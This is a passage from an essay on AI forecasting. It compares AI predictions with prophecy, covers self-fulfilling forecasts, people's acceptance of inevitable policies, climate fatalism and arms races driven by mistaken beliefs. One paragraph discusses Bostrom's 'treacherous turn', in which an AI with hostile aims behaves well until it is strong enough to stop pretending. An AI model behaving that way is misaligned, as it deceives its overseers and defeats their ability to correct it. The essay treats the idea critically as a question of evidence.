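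Examining a threat can tell us much more than asking whether the fear of it sounds religious. Idle Words recounts that in 1945, before the first atomic test, someone at Los Alamos asked a biblical-sounding question, whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could be confident because they understood the laws involved fairly well. Nobody understands what goes on inside large AI models that well, so no similar calculation can yet confirm or dismiss the fear of AI.

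Critics have a stronger case when they point to failed predictions. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able within twenty years to do any work a person can do. O'Sullivan observes that people have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades ever since, which is soon enough to attract investment but distant enough that nobody is held to the prediction. This was a fair description for about fifty years, but it no longer is. If the predicted date were simply being pushed back as time passed, the expected wait would stay the same, but on the forecasting site Metaculus it fell from about 50 years in 2020 to about seven in early 2026.

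Some of the supposed prophets have also made predictions that came true. In 1990, Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world's best chess players by 2000, and IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion in 1997. In 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 16 percent or more, while the more moderate researcher Paul Christiano put it at 8 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, a result Yudkowsky had considered at least twice as likely as Christiano had. But in 1999 Yudkowsky wrongly expected nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity to arrive by about 2010. Even successful predictions about what AI can do, such as those about chess and mathematics, are little help in judging predictions of disaster.

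People can measure the accuracy of forecasts that have a date, a definition and a probability, which is the most important way such forecasts differ from prophecy. If events that a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance happen only half the time, the forecaster will soon lose credibility.

### Three texts against the list

The table compares Andreessen's manifesto, Amodei's January essay and MIRI's *The Problem* on the six features. The entries are judgments. Those for Andreessen and MIRI are based mainly on the passages that Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss.

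| | Andreessen's manifesto | Amodei's January essay | MIRI's *The Problem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixed end of history** | No, growth goes on without limit | Partly, an inevitable test with an open result | Partly, extinction unless governments act |
| **Salvation or doom** | Salvation | Both possible, with lesser harms between | Doom |
| **An elect** | Yes, the people who build technology | Partly, the people closest to AI | Partly, the few who take the danger seriously |
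| **Godlike beings** | No, AI multiplies human intelligence | Partly, millions of "geniuses" with physical limits | Yes |
| **Moving dates** | No date | Yes, by about a year | No firm date |
| **Immunity to disproof** | Largely | Mostly not | Partly |

Andreessen's manifesto most resembles a creed in form. Many of its sentences begin with "We believe", and it treats critics as enemies of progress. But it lacks the godlike machine that most critics consider central to the religion of AI. MIRI's text has both the machine and the apocalypse, but it calls on governments to prevent the event it predicts, whereas believers in the Last Judgment don't think anyone can prevent it.

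Amodei's shifting date for powerful AI is the clearest example of what O'Sullivan complains about. In October 2024, Amodei thought it might be one to two years away, and in January 2026 he used the same words, so his earliest date had slipped by about a year in fifteen months. Both times, he also said it could take considerably longer.

The idea of an elect matters for governance even if every prediction comes true. Amodei may be right that people who don't build AI tend to misjudge it, but if only builders can judge the danger, the public has to rely on people who profit from building. Barkett makes a related point about the two essays from 2024, in which people in poor countries benefit from AI but have no part in deciding what companies build or which risks are acceptable. Thelot asks who could afford the promised escape from the body. These concerns don't make powerful AI less likely,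 but they are a good reason to let more people decide what happens if it arrives.

### Beliefs that no evidence could change

The religious comparison is fairest when applied to claims that nothing could disprove. Andreessen writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology." If a problem remains unsolved, he can say that people haven't yet used enough technology. Fisher and Severini note that Kurzweil calls the Singularity humanity's "destiny". People can check his predicted date in the 2040s, but if the Singularity hasn't happened by then, he can choose a later date and still call it destiny.

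Some pessimists have a similar problem. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the idea that an AI with hostile aims might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. This possibility is a good reason not to trust good behavior too much. But if someone treats bad behavior as proof of danger and good behavior as proof of deception, no test could weaken their belief that the AI is dangerous.

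Yudkowsky himself explained what is wrong with this in another 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Suppose a person puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent and is awaiting the result of a safety test. If she thinks a bad result is 90 percent likely and would raise her estimate to 52 percent, then a good result must lower it to 32 percent, because the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, must average 50 percent. A bad result should therefore alarm her only if a good one would reassure her. Pessimists can answer the charge by naming results that would reassure them. For example, they might say they would worry less if researchers could read the internal workings of much more capable models and kept finding no hidden aims.

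Amodei does better on this point than on the others. He writes that an honest search for evidence of danger must also be able to "turn up evidence of a lack of danger", and he lists ways his concerns could prove moot. He also called a substantial slowdown untenable, but changed his mind within eight months.

Skeptics can also hold beliefs of this kind. Someone who says that AI only remixes human work should be able to describe an achievement that would count as more than remixing. If proving the Riemann hypothesis would not count, it is hard to think of an achievement that would.

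## How believing in inevitability changes what people do

Beliefs about AI can affect the future they describe, because investors, officials and researchers act on them. Amodei calls the belief in certain doom self-fulfilling, and critics of the AI industry say the same about the belief that nobody can stop the technology. Either claim about cause and effect could be wrong, since predictions can change events a great deal or hardly at all, and can even prevent what they predict.

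### A run on the bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Robert Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. A rumor spreads that it is insolvent, and depositors line up to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so this one fails, although it would have survived for years without the rumor. Whoever spread the rumor can then cite the failure as proof that it was true from the start. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false description of a situation that leads people to behave in a way that makes it true.

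Another of his examples is closer to the AI race. Two nations believe that war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps cause it. Fisher and Severini see a similar loop in AI, where the belief that the technology will transform society creates pressure to build it first.

In a footnote, Merton mentioned the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes people's behavior so much that it fails to come true. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have been one, and MIRI hopes its warnings about superintelligence will be too.

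A warning can also help to cause what it warns against. Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). In the legend, Laius hears that his son will kill him and abandons the baby, who therefore grows up not knowing his father and later kills him. Something similar may have happened with AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not want to accelerate AGI, but Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate it, by interesting many people in it and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

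Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at first. He could stipulate that the bank in his example was solvent, but nobody can check whether an AI slowdown was possible before people stopped believing in one. Someone who calls the inevitability of AI a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore assumes that events could have gone differently, which is what people who believe AI is inevitable deny.

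### Two opposite forecasts that both come true

People's reactions to a forecast can make it wrong. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that such reactions make economic forecasting impossible, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a separate paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts proved that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

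Let *x* be the published forecast, as a number from 0 to 1, and let *R*(*x*) be the outcome, on the same scale, after people react to it. The forecast is correct if *R*(*x*) = *x*. On a graph with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, these correct forecasts are the points where the curve of *R* meets the diagonal. The curve starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication.

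The proof doesn't say how many such points there are. Suppose that *x* is the chance people give to governments slowing AI down by 2030, and that this expectation affects the real chance. When hardly anyone expects a slowdown, officials don't hire inspectors and companies don't prepare to comply. In the middle range, expectations matter more, because many governments will act only if they think others will, as in the stag hunt, where a state should slow only if it puts the chance of its rival slowing above two in three. With invented numbers, the real chance might be:

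- 5% + *x*/2 if *x* is below 30%
- 1.5*x* − 25% if *x* is between 30% and 70%
- 45% + *x*/2 if *x* is above 70%

| Chance people expect | Real chance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 95% |

A trusted forecaster who announces a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance will be right, but the 50 percent forecast is unstable. If people come to expect 55 percent, the real chance becomes 57.5 percent, and as they keep adjusting their expectations to the real chance, both climb toward 90 percent. If expectations instead drop slightly below 50 percent, both fall toward 10 percent.

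In this example, the pessimist's forecast is accurate, but its accuracy doesn't show that a slowdown was hopeless. That depends on what would have happened if people had believed something else. Encouragement can also fail. A campaign that raises expectations from 10 percent to 40 percent raises the real chance to only 35 percent. People notice the gap and lower their expectations, and both figures fall back to where they began.

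The curve could easily have a different shape. If the real chance were 5 percent plus half of *x* for every *x*, only a forecast of 10 percent would be correct. For two different forecasts to be correct and those between them wrong, the real chance has to rise faster than expectations over some range. If the real chance were 3 percent whatever people believed, a slowdown would be close to impossible and pessimism would do no harm.

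Nobody has measured this curve for AI. In September, soon after Amodei promised to give evaluators access, Altman made the same promise, which is slight evidence that expectations matter. President Trump dismissed Amodei's call, which is evidence that some of the most important people don't respond to expectations. But expectations can matter even if there is only one correct forecast. Suppose a new law directly adds five percentage points in the version where the real chance is always 5% + *x*/2. The correct forecast then rises from 10% to 20%, because people also come to expect more and act accordingly.

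Whether a forecast fulfills itself also depends on who hears it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. Expectations become self-fulfilling when nearly everyone is a tracker. In the AI debate, a company that races because its rivals do is a tracker, while a donor who funds safety research because nobody else does is a hermit. Telling everyone that AI is unstoppable could therefore discourage some opponents and recruit new ones.

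The 1954 result is also less useful in practice than it sounds because, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster has to know the whole curve, including how far people will believe the forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that in some otherwise well-behaved model economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

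There may also be no correct forecast if the actual chance of catastrophe jumps as the published forecast changes. Suppose that governments ban a dangerous AI system if the published chance of catastrophe is at least 50 percent, that the ban always works, and that catastrophe is certain without it. Any forecast below 50 percent then makes catastrophe certain, and any forecast of 50 percent or more prevents it, so no published forecast can match the actual chance.

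Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can cope even with jumps if they can choose among forecasts at random. In the example, a forecaster could toss a coin to decide between announcing 49 percent and 51 percent. Catastrophe would follow half the time, so the forecasts would be right on average. But they would be terrible forecasts to publish, because always announcing 51 percent would prevent every catastrophe. Perdomo shows more generally that predictions can pass very demanding tests of accuracy while explaining none of the variation in what happens.

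People who warn about AI should not always want their warnings to prove accurate, because a published risk estimate that leads governments to act will look exaggerated afterwards. But a forecaster who inflates the danger to provoke action will lose credibility if people find out, and the next warning will have less effect.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write that a forecaster can predict well by learning how the world works or by steering it toward the prediction. Most forecasters can only do the first, but the head of an AI company can also spend billions of dollars to make a prediction come true. That person's good record is therefore weaker evidence of what would have happened without the effort.

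### Do people accept what they cannot avoid?

Hearing that something is inevitable might also change what people want. Psychologists have studied this with elections, fees and traffic laws, but none of the experiments below is about AI.

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts attributed to experts, ranging from a clear victory for Al Gore to one for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's victory would be on a scale from 1 to 9. Republicans found a Gore victory more desirable when they thought he was likely to win, and Democrats found it less desirable when they thought he was likely to lose. People who belonged to neither party showed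 no clear change, perhaps because they cared less.

In a second experiment, 203 Stanford students read that tuition had a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of changing over the next three years, by either a small or a very large amount. Students found a large increase less undesirable when it was more likely, and a large decrease less attractive when it was less likely. Likelihood had no such effect on their views of small changes.

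These results suggest that people start to make peace with an outcome before it happens. The size of the effect is uncertain because Kay and colleagues reported significance tests but no standardized effect sizes. At least one printed statistic, for Democrats' ratings of Bush, also doesn't match the marginal significance level reported beside it. The effect had limits, since students still disliked higher tuition even when it was likely.

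Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that complete certainty may affect people differently from high probability. They told 76 undergraduates that experts favored lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

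Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain were more favorable to it (standardized effect 0.26). Students who thought it was only likely were less favorable (−0.18), though this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects were stronger among frequent drivers (0.41 and −0.40), and neither appeared among those who seldom drove.

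The second experiment tested how 258 Americans reacted to news of a ban on using cell phones while driving. Those who read that the ban was certain said that using a phone in the car mattered less to them, while those who read that it might still fail said that it mattered more. This resistance was about equally strong whether the chance of failure was small or reasonable. Neither effect appeared when the news concerned India, which makes it less likely that people simply assumed a law was better if it was certain to happen.

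If these findings apply to AI, the difference between "almost certain" and "certain" could matter politically. People who hear that AI will probably replace most workers might fight it, but if they hear that nothing can prevent this, they might decide it isn't so bad. The two papers partly conflict, though. Kay and colleagues found that acceptance grew as an outcome went from unlikely to likely, whereas Laurin and colleagues found resistance to a restriction that was very likely. One possible explanation is that people resist losing a freedom more than they resist paying a fee. The groups were also small, with about 25 people per condition in the speed-limit study and 32 in the other, and both papers measured opinions rather than protests or votes.

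Laurin later studied real events. Her paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies, one of which she had registered in advance. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the samples:

- **Plastic bottles:** Laurin surveyed 29 San Franciscans the day before a ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 the following week. The later group liked the ban more.
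- **Smoking:** She surveyed 127 smokers in Ontario two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 two days after it began. The later group recalled having smoked less in those places.
- **Donald Trump:** She surveyed 621 Americans three times around his inauguration in January 2017. Afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more positive about him as had become more negative.

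Everyone in these studies already expected the change, so Laurin argues that acceptance increases further when an expected event becomes real. She told the Association for Psychological Science in *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that this is when people feel stuck with it. The first study was very small, and the first two compared different people before and after the change, so some of the difference may come from who answered.

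A much larger set of studies supports the part about timing. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* uses survey data from 49,674 people and six preregistered experiments with 4,629 participants. People resisted policies more while governments were planning them than after the policies had begun. The paper's explanation, which differs from Laurin's, is that before a policy starts, people focus on what they will personally lose in the transition and think less about what society will gain.

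If people get used to changes once they happen, companies have a reason to release powerful AI quickly, before opponents can organize. But people might also get used to a law that limits AI, so politicians shouldn't assume that resistance on the day of the vote will last.

Some related findings have failed to replicate. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a database of replications, records that two experiments in Japan in 2026 did not reproduce the effects of a 2005 study by Kay and other colleagues, which was about how people justify their society, not about likely outcomes. Kay and colleagues also drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024) discusses a large failed replication of one of that theory's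 standard experiments. These failures don't refute the studies of elections and traffic laws, but they are reasons to repeat those studies with larger samples.

An experiment about AI would need at least three groups. One would read that powerful AI is certain, one that it is very likely, and one that its arrival depends on what governments decide. Laurin's results suggest that the first two groups could respond in opposite ways, so an experiment that combined them might find no effect. Researchers should also record whether people sign a petition or write to a politician, since someone can favor regulation and do nothing about it.

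### Climate fatalism and public opinion

Fatalism about climate change is the nearest comparison, because climate change is also a slow, worldwide danger that nobody can prevent alone. In 2021, Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 percent agreed that humanity is doomed.

Pessimism of this kind doesn't always lead to inaction. In *How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (2019), Jennifer Marlon and colleagues distinguished two kinds of pessimism among Americans. People who doubted that humanity would do enough were more likely to support climate policies and to be willing to act politically, while people who thought the outcome was out of human hands were less likely to do either. This is a correlation, and people who don't want to act may adopt fatalism as an excuse. But it suggests that believing we will probably fail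 affects people differently from believing that nothing we do matters.

This counts against the idea that every frightening AI forecast makes people passive. Someone who reads Lifland and colleagues' forecasts of short AI timelines, along with their call for a pause, could be more alarmed than a reader of Amodei's January essay and also more inclined to write to a senator.

Polls show many Americans would accept slower AI development. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The question pairs slower development with safety, which most people like, so it probably overstates support for slower development alone. It also doesn't measure whether people think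 the rules would work.

The Pew Research Center came closer to separating what people want from what they expect. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, about six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half said they had little or no control over whether it is used. This doesn't measure fatalism about the technology as a whole, because a person could feel powerless over the software at work and still think Congress could regulate AI companies. Both polls predate the events of 2026. A better survey would ask the same people whether they want AI development slowed, whether they think a serious attempt by governments to slow it would succeed, and how many of their fellow citizens they think agree with them.

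The last question matters because people can misjudge what others think. In a 2022 study, Gregg Sparkman and colleagues asked 6,119 Americans how many others supported major climate policies. The average guess was between 37 and 43 percent, while actual support was between 66 and 80 percent. Supporters who think they are a minority may keep quiet, which makes others think so too. If something similar is true of AI, publishing accurate polls could change what politicians consider possible, even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

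### Races against rivals who were not there

Governments also act on beliefs about each other, and secrecy makes those beliefs hard to correct. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

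The project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 because his reason for joining no longer existed. He is the only scientist known to have left on those grounds before the bomb was finished. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether it would work, others because they hoped it would shorten the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. So the mistaken belief helped start the project, but by the time it was found to be wrong, other motives were enough to keep the project going.

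Germany's leading physicists made the opposite mistake. They believed that a bomb could not be built during the war, which helped keep Germany from building one, and the news of Hiroshima astonished them. In the Soviet Union, where spies had already reported on the American work, Stalin ordered a crash program within weeks of Hiroshima, and Soviet scientists tested a bomb in 1949. The United States had been racing Germany, which had largely dropped out, and its bomb gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry.

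The "missile gap" came from overestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union had. After the Soviets launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence estimated that they might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting about his missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. In September 1961, satellite photographs helped analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The real number was about four, and the United States had many more.

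Kennedy's government expanded the American force anyway, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles along with other types. The Soviet Union responded with a huge program, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The gap Kennedy had warned about appeared a decade late, partly because of the missiles the United States had built to close it. The Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, so the false alarm can't fully explain the arms race.

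In both cases, the weapons programs continued after good information arrived. Correcting a mistake about a rival may therefore do more good before governments have funded and staffed a program. But the satellites also let each side count the other's missile silos, which made it possible for the two governments to agree on limits in 1972.

These cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, because people remember them for being mistakes. Trust can be mistaken too. For most of two decades, an American president who believed that the Soviet Union was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention would have been wrong.

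### Talking about an AI race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talking about AI development as a race has its own dangers, even if no real race exists. They said such talk could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, make it harder for countries to cooperate, and increase the risk of conflict. They suggested describing AI as a shared effort with shared benefits instead.

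One objection is that some rivals really are racing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged in 2018 that companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and that China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. American and Chinese companies' announcements and releases since then are much stronger evidence of a race. A government that refused to call this a race could make bad decisions, and its citizens would have reason to distrust it.

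"They are racing" can mean several things. A country may be racing to sell AI products, to put AI in its factories, to equip its army, or to build a superintelligence. People cite the race to superintelligence when they say there is no time for safety, but evidence of the other three is poor evidence that a country is in that race. Belief in the missile gap involved a similar mistake. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union could build large rockets, and people wrongly inferred from this how many it had built.

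Wrongly trusting a rival is worse for the state that makes the mistake, but wrongly distrusting one is worse for the two states combined. In the stag hunt described earlier, where racing alone is worth 3, a state that trusts a racing rival by mistake gets 0 instead of 2, while a state that wrongly distrusts a cautious rival gets 3 instead of 4. A leader who cares only about their own country should therefore fear misplaced trust more. But misplaced trust lowers the two states' combined total by only 1, from 4 to 3. Misplaced distrust lowers it by 5, from 8 to 3, and the state that held back loses 4 of those 5. If the payoffs of the AI race are anything like this, national leaders will exaggerate how much their rivals are racing more often than is good for the world, even when they are sincere.

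Leaders could describe the competition honestly without making it worse. A president who says that China is racing can also say what the United States would do if China slowed down, and how each side could check that the other was slowing down. Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" gives a Chinese official who would prefer to slow down nothing he could use to persuade his superiors.
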